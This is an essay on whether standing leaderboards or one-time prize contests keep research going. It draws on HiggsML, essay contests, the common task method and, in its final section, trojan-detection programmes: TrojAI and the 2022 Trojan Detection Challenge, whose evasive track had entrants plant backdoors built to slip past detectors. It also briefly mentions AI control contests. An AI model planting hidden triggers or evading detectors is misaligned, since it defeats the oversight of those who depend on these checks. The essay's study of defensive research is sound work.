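# Standing leaderboards and one-time contests in AI safety: which keeps research going

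## The two kinds of contest and what each leaves behind

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, unnoticed faults, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Some of this research comes from prize contests, in which a funder or research group states a problem, offers prize money, sets a deadline and lets anyone enter. Some contests ask for something a computer can score, typically a program that makes predictions about data. Others, called idea contests, ask for essays, proposals or arguments, which judges rank by their own opinion. An idea contest closes once the judges have named the winners.

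Prize money attracts a few months of attention. Organisers usually also hope for follow-on work, meaning research on the contest's question after the payout, whether by entrants or by people who never entered. Only some contests get it. One natural explanation is that the successful ones left a shared artifact, meaning anything reusable that a contest leaves to the public, such as a dataset, a set of trained models, scoring code or a ranking. This is plausible, but artifacts also make follow-on work easier to count, so contests that leave them may only appear to produce more of it.

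Two contests from outside AI safety illustrate the difference, since both are documented well enough to follow from one stage to the next.

### A scored contest, from launch to its tenth year

In May 2014, data scientists and physicists from ATLAS, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory near Geneva, launched the Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge, or HiggsML. ATLAS and a sister experiment had published their observation of the Higgs boson, a particle, two years earlier. Entrants had to write a program that searched simulated particle collisions supplied by ATLAS for the small share in which a Higgs boson appears and decays into two tau particles. The rest were "background", other processes that look similar. CERN promised cash for the top three scores and did not require knowledge of physics (*Higgs boson machine-learning challenge*, 2014).

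From the launch, outsiders could download a dataset of collisions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020), co-written by David Rousseau, one of the organisers, reports that it contained 250,000 collisions, each with 30 measured or derived quantities and the right answer. The organisers withheld the answers for the rest of the original 800,000 or so collisions. These formed the held-out test set, which entrants could not learn from and organisers used only for scoring.

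The score was the "approximate median significance", or AMS. It is roughly the strength of evidence for the Higgs boson, in standard deviations, that a physicist could expect from using the program:

AMS = √( 2 [ (s + b + 10) · ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s ] )

Here s is the weighted count of true Higgs collisions the program picks out, and b is the weighted count of background collisions it picks out by mistake. The weights make the totals match the data ATLAS took in 2012. The 10 prevents extremely high scores when b is close to zero.

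A benchmark combines a dataset, a fixed task and a scoring rule so that people can compare different methods. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, define it as a task, a metric and a means of authenticating the result. A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their score on a benchmark. HiggsML had two leaderboards. Entrants could watch one during the contest, while the other decided the prizes using a separate part of the held-out data that stayed hidden until the end. Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, describe an entrant who set his computer to resubmit slightly altered versions of his program five times a day, the maximum. He reached the top of the public ranking but dropped to seventh or eighth (accounts differ) on the hidden data.

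The contest closed on 15 September 2014 with 1,785 teams and 35,772 submissions, according to the organisers' HiggsML site. In November the organisers announced prizes of $7,000, $4,000 and $2,000, and Rousseau said in ATLAS's *Machine Learning Wins the Higgs Challenge* (2014) that the project was only half-way through. The organisers had taken the dataset offline when the contest ended, so outsiders then had less to work with than entrants had had in June. ATLAS promised in November to bring it back, and by the following March the data were on CERN's Open Data Portal, a permanent public archive. ATLAS (2015) gave public demand as the reason.

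The re-released version, the ATLAS collaboration's *Dataset from the ATLAS Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge 2014* (2014), differs from the first in that it contains all 818,238 collisions with every answer and weight, and a column marking which collisions were used for training, the public ranking and the final ranking. An outsider can rebuild most of the contest from this dataset, the scoring formula, and the account of the design and results in *The Higgs boson machine learning challenge* by Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues (2015).

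Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that the team hesitated before releasing everything, because this gave later users the largest possible dataset but left no held-out test set for an independent check on their results. Teachers, bloggers, doctoral students and researchers have used the data extensively since, and some have made mistakes. Some let their programs read the weight on each collision, though the documentation warned against it. The weight nearly reveals whether the collision is Higgs or background, so a program that reads it scores very well without learning anything useful. Others scored their programs on part of the data without scaling the weights back up. (AMS is close to s/√b, so halving the data halves both s and b and divides the score by √2.) Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin think claims well above the winner's 3.81 most likely come from overtraining, in which a program fits the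 quirks of its particular data. A thorough later reanalysis with modern software also reached 3.81, but much faster.

Catching such mistakes is part of a leaderboard's upkeep, which takes continuing labour and money because someone has to check entries, fix errors and add harder tasks. CERN's archive keeps the HiggsML data safe, but CERN expressly declines to endorse anything people do with it, and nobody there is responsible for checking their scores.

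Ten years after the first contest, some of the same organisers ran a second, this time on measuring the Higgs signal with reliable error bars. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, permanently released 280 million simulated collisions and kept another 120 million private so that they could check later claims for overtraining. This filled a gap left by the 2015 release. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, write of the data's "possible use as a standard benchmark". The caution is sensible, since archiving data doesn't ensure that anyone will reuse it.

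### An essay contest over the same stages

In the mid-2010s, a committee at Tufts University ran an essay contest for undergraduates and young professionals. Entrants had to write as if for *The Economist* in 2026, describing Europe and its place in the world. The committee chose two winners, students at New York University and Princeton, who each received $200 and recognition at a conference. The contest left behind the prompt, the winners' names and their essays. Someone could write a better essay today, but there would be no way to establish that it was better, because the committee ranked entries by its own judgment and has finished its work.

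The number of entries makes little difference to this. *Visions of a World After COVID-19*, a competition openDemocracy held with University College London, drew nearly 1,000 entries, more than half the number of teams in HiggsML. The judges announced their choice, and readers could then read the grand-prize essay.

An idea contest can continue past that point. In the German Civic Innovation Platform's *First idea contest*, 25 winning teams went on to a further stage, with prize money of up to 20,000 euros and a series of workshops, to turn their drafts into concepts that could win funding. Work continued because the next stage was funded, and it didn't require a dataset. The two kinds of contest can also overlap. Stolovitzky and colleagues class Britain's Longitude Prize of 1714 as an "ideation" challenge, even though a method for finding a ship's longitude can be tested on a voyage without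 relying on judges' opinions.

### Data, ranking and open entry come apart

A contest's data and ranking can survive separately. The HiggsML archive has the data without any ranking. Elsewhere a ranking stays visible but takes no new entries. In *Submissions after competition ends*, an entrant, skrish, asked the contest host DrivenData to keep scoring open because skrish's model had finished training after the deadline, with much better results on private checks. DrivenData replied that this was not currently possible. In *Allowing submission after competition end for learning purposes similar to kaggle*, xtreme (2022) made the same request to the organisers of another contest and pointed out that Kaggle, the company that had hosted HiggsML, allows it.

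Some arrangements fall between the two. In one contest on Synapse, the non-profit Sage Bionetworks' platform for biomedical challenges, the organisers planned to freeze the leaderboard on a fixed date and release the data behind it. Entrants could still submit programs for testing after that, but their scores would not count towards the ranking. *Post Challenge Submissions*, part of the platform's documentation, describes a separate leaderboard where late entries are marked "Post Challenge". All of these lack, to varying degrees, a standing leaderboard that keeps accepting and checking new entries after the contest that started it has ended.

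The arrangement an outsider finds may depend more on the host platform's defaults than on anyone's research plans. In 2022, 158 of 210 competitions ran on one of the major platforms, according to the platforms chapter of *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023).

According to Marot and colleagues, a competition puts one problem to a crowd for a couple of months, runs in several phases, ends in a single ranking, and forbids entrants to share code directly. A benchmark has one phase and usually no end date. Contributors share code, data and findings as widely as they can, and the result is a table of all submissions that anyone can sort by several scores. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) similarly contrasts the competition format, which lends itself poorly to general conclusions, with a benchmark, which is a set of varied test cases that needs no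 final ranking.

The point about code is overstated, because entrants sometimes share it while a contest is still running. Early in HiggsML, Tianqi Chen and his teammates released XGBoost, a fast general-purpose learning program, and helped rivals who wanted to use it. Many did, including some in the top ten. Chen's own team finished 45th and won a special prize, and XGBoost became one of the contest's most widely reused products.

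Marot and colleagues write that many challenges "shine briefly and are then forgotten". Rousseau had organised several himself, so the remark carries some weight, but they don't give a count. They call converting a competition into a benchmark "labour-intensive and repetitive", and they advise organisers who apply for funding to allow at least a year for work after the competition closes. Their complaint also helps make the case for the remedy they offer, Codabench, a free platform on which organisers need only supply data, scoring code and a configuration file. Codabench reduces the work of setting up a benchmark but helps less with detecting that somebody has trained on the weights.

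Prize money can be a small part of a contest's cost. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the budget for L2RPN, a 2020 contest on running an electricity grid, which had about 300 participants. The organisers spent 70,000 euros on data, 120,000 on engineering and 170,000 on design and scientific expertise. Prizes, travel and the conference came to roughly 30,000, under 8 per cent of the total. The budget includes nothing for keeping a ranking open afterwards. Richard and colleagues say that staff must analyse and publish the results once a contest ends, and they estimate that the reports generally take 100 units of effort (presumably hours), against 10 for handing out the prizes. Maintaining a standing leaderboard would add to that work.

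### What counts as continuing work

A claim that a contest "kept drawing work" can be based on any of four measures, and the two kinds of contest do not start out equal on them.

New leaderboard entries are the most direct measure of continued research. An idea contest has no standing leaderboard, so it always scores zero on this measure. Entry counts also overstate activity. HiggsML's 35,772 submissions averaged about 20 per team, and some were submitted automatically on a timer.

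Papers that use the artifact have the same built-in bias, and a researcher may use a convenient dataset to test a method without caring about the question the dataset was built to study.

Counting all papers on a contest's question, whether or not they use its artifact, allows a fair comparison between essay contests and scored contests. These papers are harder to collect, since somebody has to decide what counts as the same question, but leaving them out can mislead badly. Benato and colleagues list four families of methods for handling uncertainty in particle physics, with dozens of papers among them, and complain that researchers reported results on different ad hoc datasets. The lack of a common dataset made the methods hard to compare but did not stop the work, and a count of papers using a shared dataset would have missed much of it.

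The remaining measure is the number of researchers new to the question who return to it after the prizes are paid. HiggsML did attract newcomers. Stolovitzky and colleagues report that none of its top ten entrants were particle physicists, and the winner, Gábor Melis, was a graduate in software engineering and mathematics. But someone who enters once for fun has not joined the field, so these results don't show how many researchers the contest added.

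Citations are easy to count, but on their own they are a poor substitute for all this. They are spread across several sources. The HiggsML organisers ask users to cite their workshop paper, the CERN archive asks them to cite the dataset's own identifier, and Chakkappai and colleagues cite the paper and the Kaggle page. Citation counts don't separate use of the data from passing mentions, or sound studies from those that misused the weights. They also favour contests with artifacts, even where the influence is equal. ATLAS gave the dataset an identifier so that people could cite it as they would a paper, but an essay on a web page has no identifier, and a researcher who takes an idea from it may not cite it.

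Even a complete count of the work that followed a contest would not show how much of it the contest caused. Benato and colleagues credit HiggsML with having "significantly heightened interest" in machine learning among particle physicists, and they note that deep learning has gained ground in the field since. Both may be true, but experiments at CERN's collider already used machine learning before 2014, mostly boosted decision trees. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin recall that papers had also pointed to the potential of deep learning there while the method was sweeping other fields. Similarly, Chen wrote XGBoost because his earlier research code was too slow, and he might well have released it without the contest. The organisers also chose a fashionable subject on purpose, describing it on the HiggsML site as one of the "most recent and hottest playgrounds". Such a subject would have attracted papers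 in the following years with or without prizes.

A contest's effect is the difference between the work that followed it and the work that would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the latter, so they have to estimate it, for instance from similar questions that never had a contest or from the trend in papers before the launch. Benato and colleagues state HiggsML's influence without doing either.

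## Why a shared test might keep people working, and the rival explanations

The argument for shared artifacts starts with the effort of building a test. A researcher with a new idea needs a way to test it, and if none exists, has to build one. Richard and colleagues report that several people spent more than a year on the simulated grid and data for L2RPN, the electricity-grid contest. That work is the same whether the builders go on to try one idea or fifty, and once they release the test, other researchers can skip it.

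A shared test also makes a result easier to publish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing one on a relevant benchmark. Authors who use the common benchmark can make that comparison with little extra work, while those who invent a private test must also persuade reviewers that the test is fair.

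Benchmarks help newcomers most, because people outside a field don't know which questions its members consider open or what would count as an answer, and a benchmark defines both. The Simons Foundation, announcing a lecture on the subject, wrote that shared datasets and metrics "lower barriers to entry". A ranking also shows what remains unsolved, at least as the benchmark defines it, because anyone can see how far the top score is from a perfect score.

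### The common task method

This reasoning goes back to American speech and language research in the 1980s. Funders had lost faith in the field. John Pierce, who had managed the team that invented the transistor, complained that researchers built elaborate systems from which "no simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained". Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting funding in the mid-1980s, through the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, by emphasising evaluation. They write that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

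The linguist Mark Liberman calls the resulting arrangement the "common task" method and describes how it worked in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). Organisers consulted researchers, then published a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote the scoring software and published it at the start too. Researchers received training data and a practice test, while the organisers held back other data for periodic public evaluations. When the results came out, participants had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and one another.

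Some researchers hated the shared test, and Liberman quotes the complaint that it was "like being in first grade again". He thinks it worked anyway, partly because funders could measure progress and so had grounds to keep paying. Automatic scoring also led researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year to test themselves every hour. Swapping methods and results on the same data became so valuable that "many research groups joined without funding".

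That last claim matters most here because it is the only one that separates the effect of the shared test from that of DARPA's money. It is thinly documented, though, since Liberman gives no count of the unfunded groups. He also has a stake in the answer because he works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared language data.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes the speed of recent machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code, and setting challenges with a score and a public ranking. He also describes what goes wrong when one is missing. Without a challenge, nobody has defined the task. Without shared code, entrants can't build on each other's work, as in Netflix's $1 million contest to predict which films its customers would like. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, researchers can't compare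 methods on a common dataset.

Donoho writes that competitions "don't, inevitably, produce lasting results or knowledge", because random tweaks that happened to score well can win a close one. He thinks the work continues only if a community of researchers cares about checking and reusing what others have done. One of his examples suggests that a ranking isn't always necessary. Seurat, a software package for analysing the genes active in single cells, spread through its field so fast that a colleague told him he had no choice but to use it. He attributes its success to how easy it was to adopt, and his account involves no leaderboard.

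Two 2025 papers argue for extending the method. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues propose a growing collection of shared challenges for science and engineering. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* calls for community-maintained leaderboards to ensure "sustained progress". Both papers support their proposals with lists of famous successes, such as the ImageNet image-recognition data and the Atari games. Such lists can't show how often a shared test leads to lasting work, because they leave out the tests that nobody used.

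### An illustrative example

Suppose, for illustration, that building a test for some question takes 6 researcher-months, trying one idea takes 2, and a publishable result is worth 5 months' work to the person who gets it. Without an existing test, a researcher spends 6 + 2 = 8 months on something worth 5, so nobody takes up the question. If a contest has left a test behind, anyone with an idea spends only 2 months to gain 5.

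The result depends on how long the test takes to build. If it took less than three months, a researcher would come out ahead even after building one alone, and a shared test would make little difference. A group with several ideas can also use one test for all of them. Three ideas would take 12 months, 6 to build the test and 6 to try the ideas, and return 15. That group would go ahead without a shared test, and so might its competitors, each building its own. Particle physicists did roughly this with their methods for handling uncertainty, which is why Benato and colleagues complained about ad hoc datasets. So a shared test should matter most where tests take a long time to build and for people who want to try only one or two ideas.

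In practice, not every idea succeeds, and success gets rarer as the best methods approach the ceiling. Liberman reports as general experience that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, then level off at a point that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Suppose an idea has an 80 per cent chance of beating the best score when the test comes out, and this chance shrinks by a fifth every year. When the test comes out, an entrant can expect 5 × 0.8 = 4 months' worth of result for 2 months of work. Entry is worthwhile as long as the chance of success stays above 2/5, or 40 per cent.

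Suppose also that upkeep takes three months a year and that four people consider entering each year, with one idea each.

| Years since release | Chance that an idea succeeds | Expected gain per entrant (months) | Gain of four entrants, less upkeep (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +2.0 | +5.0 |
| 1 | 64% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 51% | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 41% | +0.05 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 33% | −0.4 | nobody enters |

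Two years after a leaderboard's release, its upkeep begins to cost more than the entrants gain. Entrants don't pay for the upkeep, so they keep entering for another two years. Whoever does pay has less and less reason to continue, unless a funder values the answers for their own sake.

Letting the upkeep lapse can end entry early. Suppose reviewers distrust a score that nobody has checked, so that it is worth three months to its author and not five. One year after release, a 64 per cent chance of 3 months is worth 1.92, which is less than the 2 it costs to try. Organisers can instead add harder tasks and restore the chance of success, but then they pay part of the original six months again. (The example ignores the wear on a held-out test set that many people reuse.)

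### Repeated contests instead of a standing test

A published test may start losing its value for evaluating today's language models on the day it is released, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the test and its answers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they tried showed detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online, and they would give up some reproducibility for scores people can trust.

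Their remedy is a steady supply of new, time-limited competitions in which thousands of teams start the same task at the same time. For example, the 1,625 teams in CAFA 5 predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime.

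This position is sometimes useful to advocates of shared artifacts, but it supports only half of their case. Sculley and colleagues agree that fixed benchmarks such as ImageNet drove rapid progress in computer vision. For generative AI, they want to replace such benchmarks with "repeatable processes and procedures", so the host and its routine would last while each dataset is used up. They also acknowledge that tests with regularly refreshed data cost more to maintain, and that many fields have no source of fresh data. All of them did the work at Kaggle, which hosts competitions of the kind they recommend. They are concerned with whether scores are trustworthy, and a field could get trustworthy scores from contests that everyone forgets between rounds.

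### The case for idea contests, and the 2026 debate on prizes

A benchmark requires somebody to know what to measure. For each unsolved problem in his field, Liberman asks which series of tasks would lead to success, which metrics suit each task and which datasets each step needs. No program can score the answers against held-out data, but people can address the questions in essays, which an idea contest can fund.

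In the example, a good essay could shorten the work of building a test by settling what to measure. If it cut that work from six months to two, a researcher would spend four months in all on a result worth five, so entering would be worthwhile even without an artifact. A good argument also needs no upkeep, though it may go out of date. But somebody still has to build the test, so how much an idea contest achieves after the payout depends on how often someone acts on an essay, which the judges can't ensure.

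In August 2026, a forum post about funding AI safety proposed more prizes for the field. The post treats a prize as payment for work that has already proved valuable. It argues that this suits problems where nobody can predict the winner and solutions are easy to check. Checking a mathematical proof, for instance, is often far easier than finding one, but judging whether a policy idea is good may be harder than coming up with it.

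On this basis the post ranks areas of safety work, with hardware as the most promising. A prize could specify in detail what a working prototype must do, for example a device that restricts a data centre to running AI models and prevents it from training new ones. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, falls in between. A contest could ask for a weak model that catches a stronger one's malicious actions with some minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and according to the post, a solution probably can't be specified tightly enough for a detailed technical prize. The post considers looser options, such as a very large prize awarded by a diverse panel of researchers, or regular prizes for the best papers, though judging the papers would be subjective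 and might not be a good use of experts' time.

One sceptical reply came from someone who still wanted more experiments with prizes but had become less hopeful about essay prizes. The writer argued that enthusiasts overrate the importance of prize money and underrate the importance of finding entrants, making it easy for them to take part and giving them fast feedback. For example, the writer thought a blog's book-review contest had been very good at surfacing writers, while some highly paid essay prizes from a large foundation had not been that good. This is one person's impression of a few contests. One benefit raised in the discussion, which counts of papers would miss, is that a prize can identify people worth hiring.

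The debate is about when a prize is a good way to buy research, and it covers little of what happens after the payout. But it matters for comparing the two kinds of contest, because organisers who follow the post's advice will hold scored contests on questions with checkable answers and leave the rest to essays, grants or nothing, and questions with checkable answers may attract more work anyway.

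### Four rival explanations

That last possibility is the **selection effect**. Organisers may have run contests with artifacts on topics that would have attracted work anyway. DARPA's programmes may be an example. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how the common task method moved attention from grand claims about intelligence to concrete problems, usually ones where a program learns from examples with known answers. Those problems may have been the ones on which progress was possible.

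**Growth of the whole field** could also make it look as if a shared test keeps people working. Donoho argues that shared practices drove the last decade's progress, but he also estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when smartphones arrived, and he describes industry's investment in deep learning as thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars' worth of computing. In a field growing like that, papers on almost any question will multiply, so a question's share of all papers in the field is a better measure than the raw count. Even a rising share can mislead, because researchers sometimes crowd around a popular benchmark for its convenience.

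**Continuing funding** is harder to separate from the shared test. DARPA paid for the data and the evaluations, and it sometimes gave winners further grants. If a funder pays only because there is a score to watch, as Church and Hestness's account of Wayne suggests, then the shared test caused the later work through the money, but not if the funder would have paid anyway. Cases where the grants end but the data stay online would help separate the two explanations. Liberman's unfunded groups would be evidence for the shared test if someone could document them. The German idea contest that paid its winning teams to continue supports the funding explanation, since work went on there without any dataset.

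The remaining explanation is **organisers who keep working**. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run roughly every two years since 1994, and the biophysicist John Moult has helped drive it from the start. Donoho praises the "exceptional persistence" of Moult and two other organisers, Isabelle Guyon and Jonathon Phillips. Richard and colleagues point out that recurring contests also keep people on a schedule, because participants expect the next round and reserve time for it. This explanation overlaps with the artifact explanation, since a standing leaderboard needs someone to maintain it. An archived dataset whose makers have moved on separates the two more clearly.

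| Rival explanation | What it predicts that the artifact explanation does not | What the artifact explanation predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Papers were already increasing before the contest, and similar questions without one gained as much | The increase starts after the release and is larger than on similar questions |
| Growth of the whole field | Papers on the question keep pace with the field, and essay topics from the same years grow equally fast | The question's share of the field's papers rises |
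| Continuing funding | Work stops when the grants end, even if the data stay online, and funded essay topics last as long | Work outlasts the grants, and groups without funding join |
| Organisers who keep working | Work stops or changes subject when particular people leave, and essay contests with persistent organisers last as long | People with no link to the organisers go on using the artifact after they leave |

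The worked example adds a prediction that none of the rival explanations makes. Releasing a test should increase work most where building one takes a lot of time or money, and hardly at all where a researcher could put one together in a few weeks.

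## Trojan detection: a short prize challenge and a five-year leaderboard

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. For example, a poisoned image classifier might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a yield sign when it has a yellow sticky note on it. A trojan detector examines a trained model and estimates whether it contains a trojan. Testing a detector properly requires hundreds of trained models, some clean and some poisoned, and a record of which is which. Few people can afford to make these themselves, so if the worked example is right, a shared test should attract a lot of outside work on a question like this.

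Two programmes built tests for trojan detection. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, paid teams to compete on a public leaderboard for about five years. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran for a few months in 2022 and again in 2023, and anyone could enter to compete for prizes.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Several universities worked under them. NIST, the agency that scored DARPA's speech evaluations, built the tests with three other laboratories. Teams without a contract could also enter the leaderboard if they named a contact at an institution.

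*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how entries were submitted and scored. At the start of a round, NIST published a training set of models with the answers. Each team wrote a detector, packed it into a container (a single file holding the program and all the software it needs) and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each one to a machine with no network connection, ran it on models the team had never seen, calculated the score and updated the public results page. Teams had to wait between submissions, but they could use a small practice server to check that a container ran.

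NIST decided against sending the hidden models out for teams to analyse on their own computers, because researchers might have inspected the models by hand and IARPA wanted detectors that work unattended. This made entry harder, since research code often needs its author to restart it or change a setting, and here nobody could step in. Contracted teams were paid to make their code run unattended, but a doctoral student with one idea had to do the same software engineering unpaid.

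Most rounds had two hidden sets. NIST used the test set for the public ranking and kept the holdout set for checking the best detectors. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a message to participants, reported that several teams had also met the target on the holdout set, so the group had not "over-fit the test dataset". Unlike the HiggsML organisers, NIST could publish both sets once a round closed and still have an independent check, because the next round used new models. In this respect TrojAI resembled the refreshed contests that Sculley and colleagues recommend, with one public results page connecting the rounds.

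By the end, the evaluators had trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets, about half of them with trojans. The models take up about 3.3 terabytes. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, cybersecurity tools and, in 2024, large language models. Reese and colleagues give the training time of one image classifier as 5 to 10 hours on a high-end processor. The image round of February 2021 had 1,583 classifiers, or about 8,000 to 16,000 processor hours of training. Each language model took far more computation, and the three language-model rounds had 194 models in total. NIST also released about 28,000 leftover models, some of them spares and others too inaccurate for a round. The catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that they "should not be considered high quality".

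### How far the detectors generalised

In the early rounds, a detector gave each model a probability p that it contained a trojan, and NIST scored the answer by cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(p) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

The final score was the average over all models, and lower was better. A detector that always answered 0.5 scored ln 2, or about 0.69, and NIST set the target at half of that, 0.345. This scoring favors cautious detectors, because answers near 0.5 never receive a large penalty. NIST therefore added a second score, the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores 50.

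The evaluators later checked whether detectors had memorised their training models and whether they worked only on the round they were built for. For the second check, they ran each detector from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the other rounds' models. One ARM team's December detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those of August and February. An SRI team's February detectors did well in February but generalised poorly to both earlier rounds. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers improved with time, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones.

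To test for memorisation, the evaluators compared each February detector's scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Scores were often better on the training models, which indicates some overfitting. But scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set, so teams had not learned the hidden answers through repeated submissions. The sealed evaluation could not, however, stop teams from tailoring detectors to the kind of model in each round. Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training passes, and that much of each round's effort went into tuning for that round.

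A smaller experiment with language models supports the same conclusion. In the April 2024 round, four teams' detectors had perfect AUROC scores. The evaluators tried those detectors on 12 further models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly chance. The sample was very small, and a similar experiment on a question-answering round found a median drop of less than 0.05. Still, NIST's *Results*, a page of the leaderboard's documentation, states that a score describes performance on one dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality. For the same reason, the number of entries overstates how much work went into trojan detection in general.

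### Paid work and outside work

Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to engage the research community more than they did, but that the datasets helped researchers around the world develop new methods. Outsiders seem to have found the data more useful than the ranking, probably because anyone could download the published models and test a detector on them without building a container or waiting for NIST's server.

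TrojAI's publication count doesn't show how much outsiders used its data. Kristopher Reese, the programme manager, told the defence-technology magazine SIGNAL Media that the programme had produced a bit more than 150 publications, which he attributes in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* to the contracted teams and the evaluation teams. The count may not even measure work on trojans very well, because the publication list in the final report includes papers on modelling sequences and learning from graphs whose titles have no obvious connection with backdoors.

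Reese gave less evidence of outside use. He said that much of the data "really seems to be a standard" for research on this kind of attack, but gave only one example. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, which had no part in the programme, used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and presented it at Black Hat, a security conference. TrojAI paid for the 150 publications but not for this follow-on work. However, Reese had more reason than anyone to mention it.

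A better measure would be the number of papers that use TrojAI data and have no author listed in the final report as a contractor or evaluator. Publication dates would also help, because the programme has ended. According to SIGNAL Media, the last contracted teams finished in December. This was evidently December 2024, since the last datasets carry that date and Reese and colleagues say a January 2025 model was released after the programme ended. If outsiders kept publishing on TrojAI data in 2025 and 2026, that would favour the artifact explanation over continuing funding. However, Reese and colleagues also write that other DARPA and IARPA programmes are looking to continue the work, so some of the same researchers may have moved to new grants.

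The data remain public. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the catalogue entry for the training models of the April 2024 language-model round, lists an update in August 2026. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the entry for the matching test set, includes a permanent identifier, which makes later use easier to trace. It is less clear whether the leaderboard still operates. IARPA's page links to it, but a results page can stay online long after scoring stops. Each new container needs a secured NIST server and staff to maintain it, and the programme that funded both has ended. If no one is running new entries, TrojAI no longer has a standing leaderboard.

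### The prize challenge of 2022

The Trojan Detection Challenge began partly as a response to TrojAI, a government programme that Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) credit in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* with advancing the subject. They note that detectors already scored above 90 per cent AUROC on existing attacks, but that some theoretical work suggested an attacker could make trojans much harder to find. They wanted to know whether detection was easy in general or only against careless attackers.

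The contest ran at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with prize money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Two pages on CodaLab, a free hosting platform, are titled *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), one for the contest and one for its evasive trojans track, and both list a $50,000 reward. This was probably one pool for the whole contest, because a later cost estimate puts total awards at $50,000. The main contest page gives a closing date of 5 November 2022, about three and a half months after the start.

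The first round had four tracks and the final round had one. In the detection track, entrants had to say which networks contained trojans. In two other tracks, they knew that every network contained one. In the first of these, they had to identify the target label, the wrong answer that the trigger produces. In the second, trigger synthesis, they had to find the trigger's position and shape in the image. In the evasive track, entrants had to plant trojans that the organisers' detectors would miss. For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new networks with one of the best evasive methods and challenged the detection entrants to find the poisoned ones.

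| Track | Score | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Target label | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Trigger synthesis | Overlap with the true trigger | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Evasive trojans | AUROC of the organisers' detectors (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. These totals combine all five tracks, so they don't show which one attracted the most people.

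A standing leaderboard would have had room for improvement only in trigger synthesis. In three of the tracks, the winner came within two points of a perfect score. In the evasive track, a score of 50 per cent already meant that the organisers' detectors were guessing. Lower scores only exploited a flaw in the scoring rule, since anyone could reverse such a detector's answers and do better than chance. Entrants used up most of the room for improvement before the prizes were awarded, whereas in the worked example it shrank over several years.

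After the contest, the organisers left the 8,000 networks, which take up over 60 gigabytes, and a starter kit with code for loading the data, running baselines and scoring results. They said in CodaLab's *Test Leaderboards Released* that they would add two more baselines but that the tables were "otherwise" final. The contest pages were still online in December 2025, with the 2022 closing dates on them.

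### Many of the same people

Mazeika and colleagues knew about TrojAI's published models but trained their own because they needed trojans designed to escape detection. They inserted the trojans by adjusting clean networks, penalising any change that made a poisoned network look different from a clean one. A count of papers that use TrojAI's data would therefore miss one of the most closely related outside projects, even though it built on TrojAI's question.

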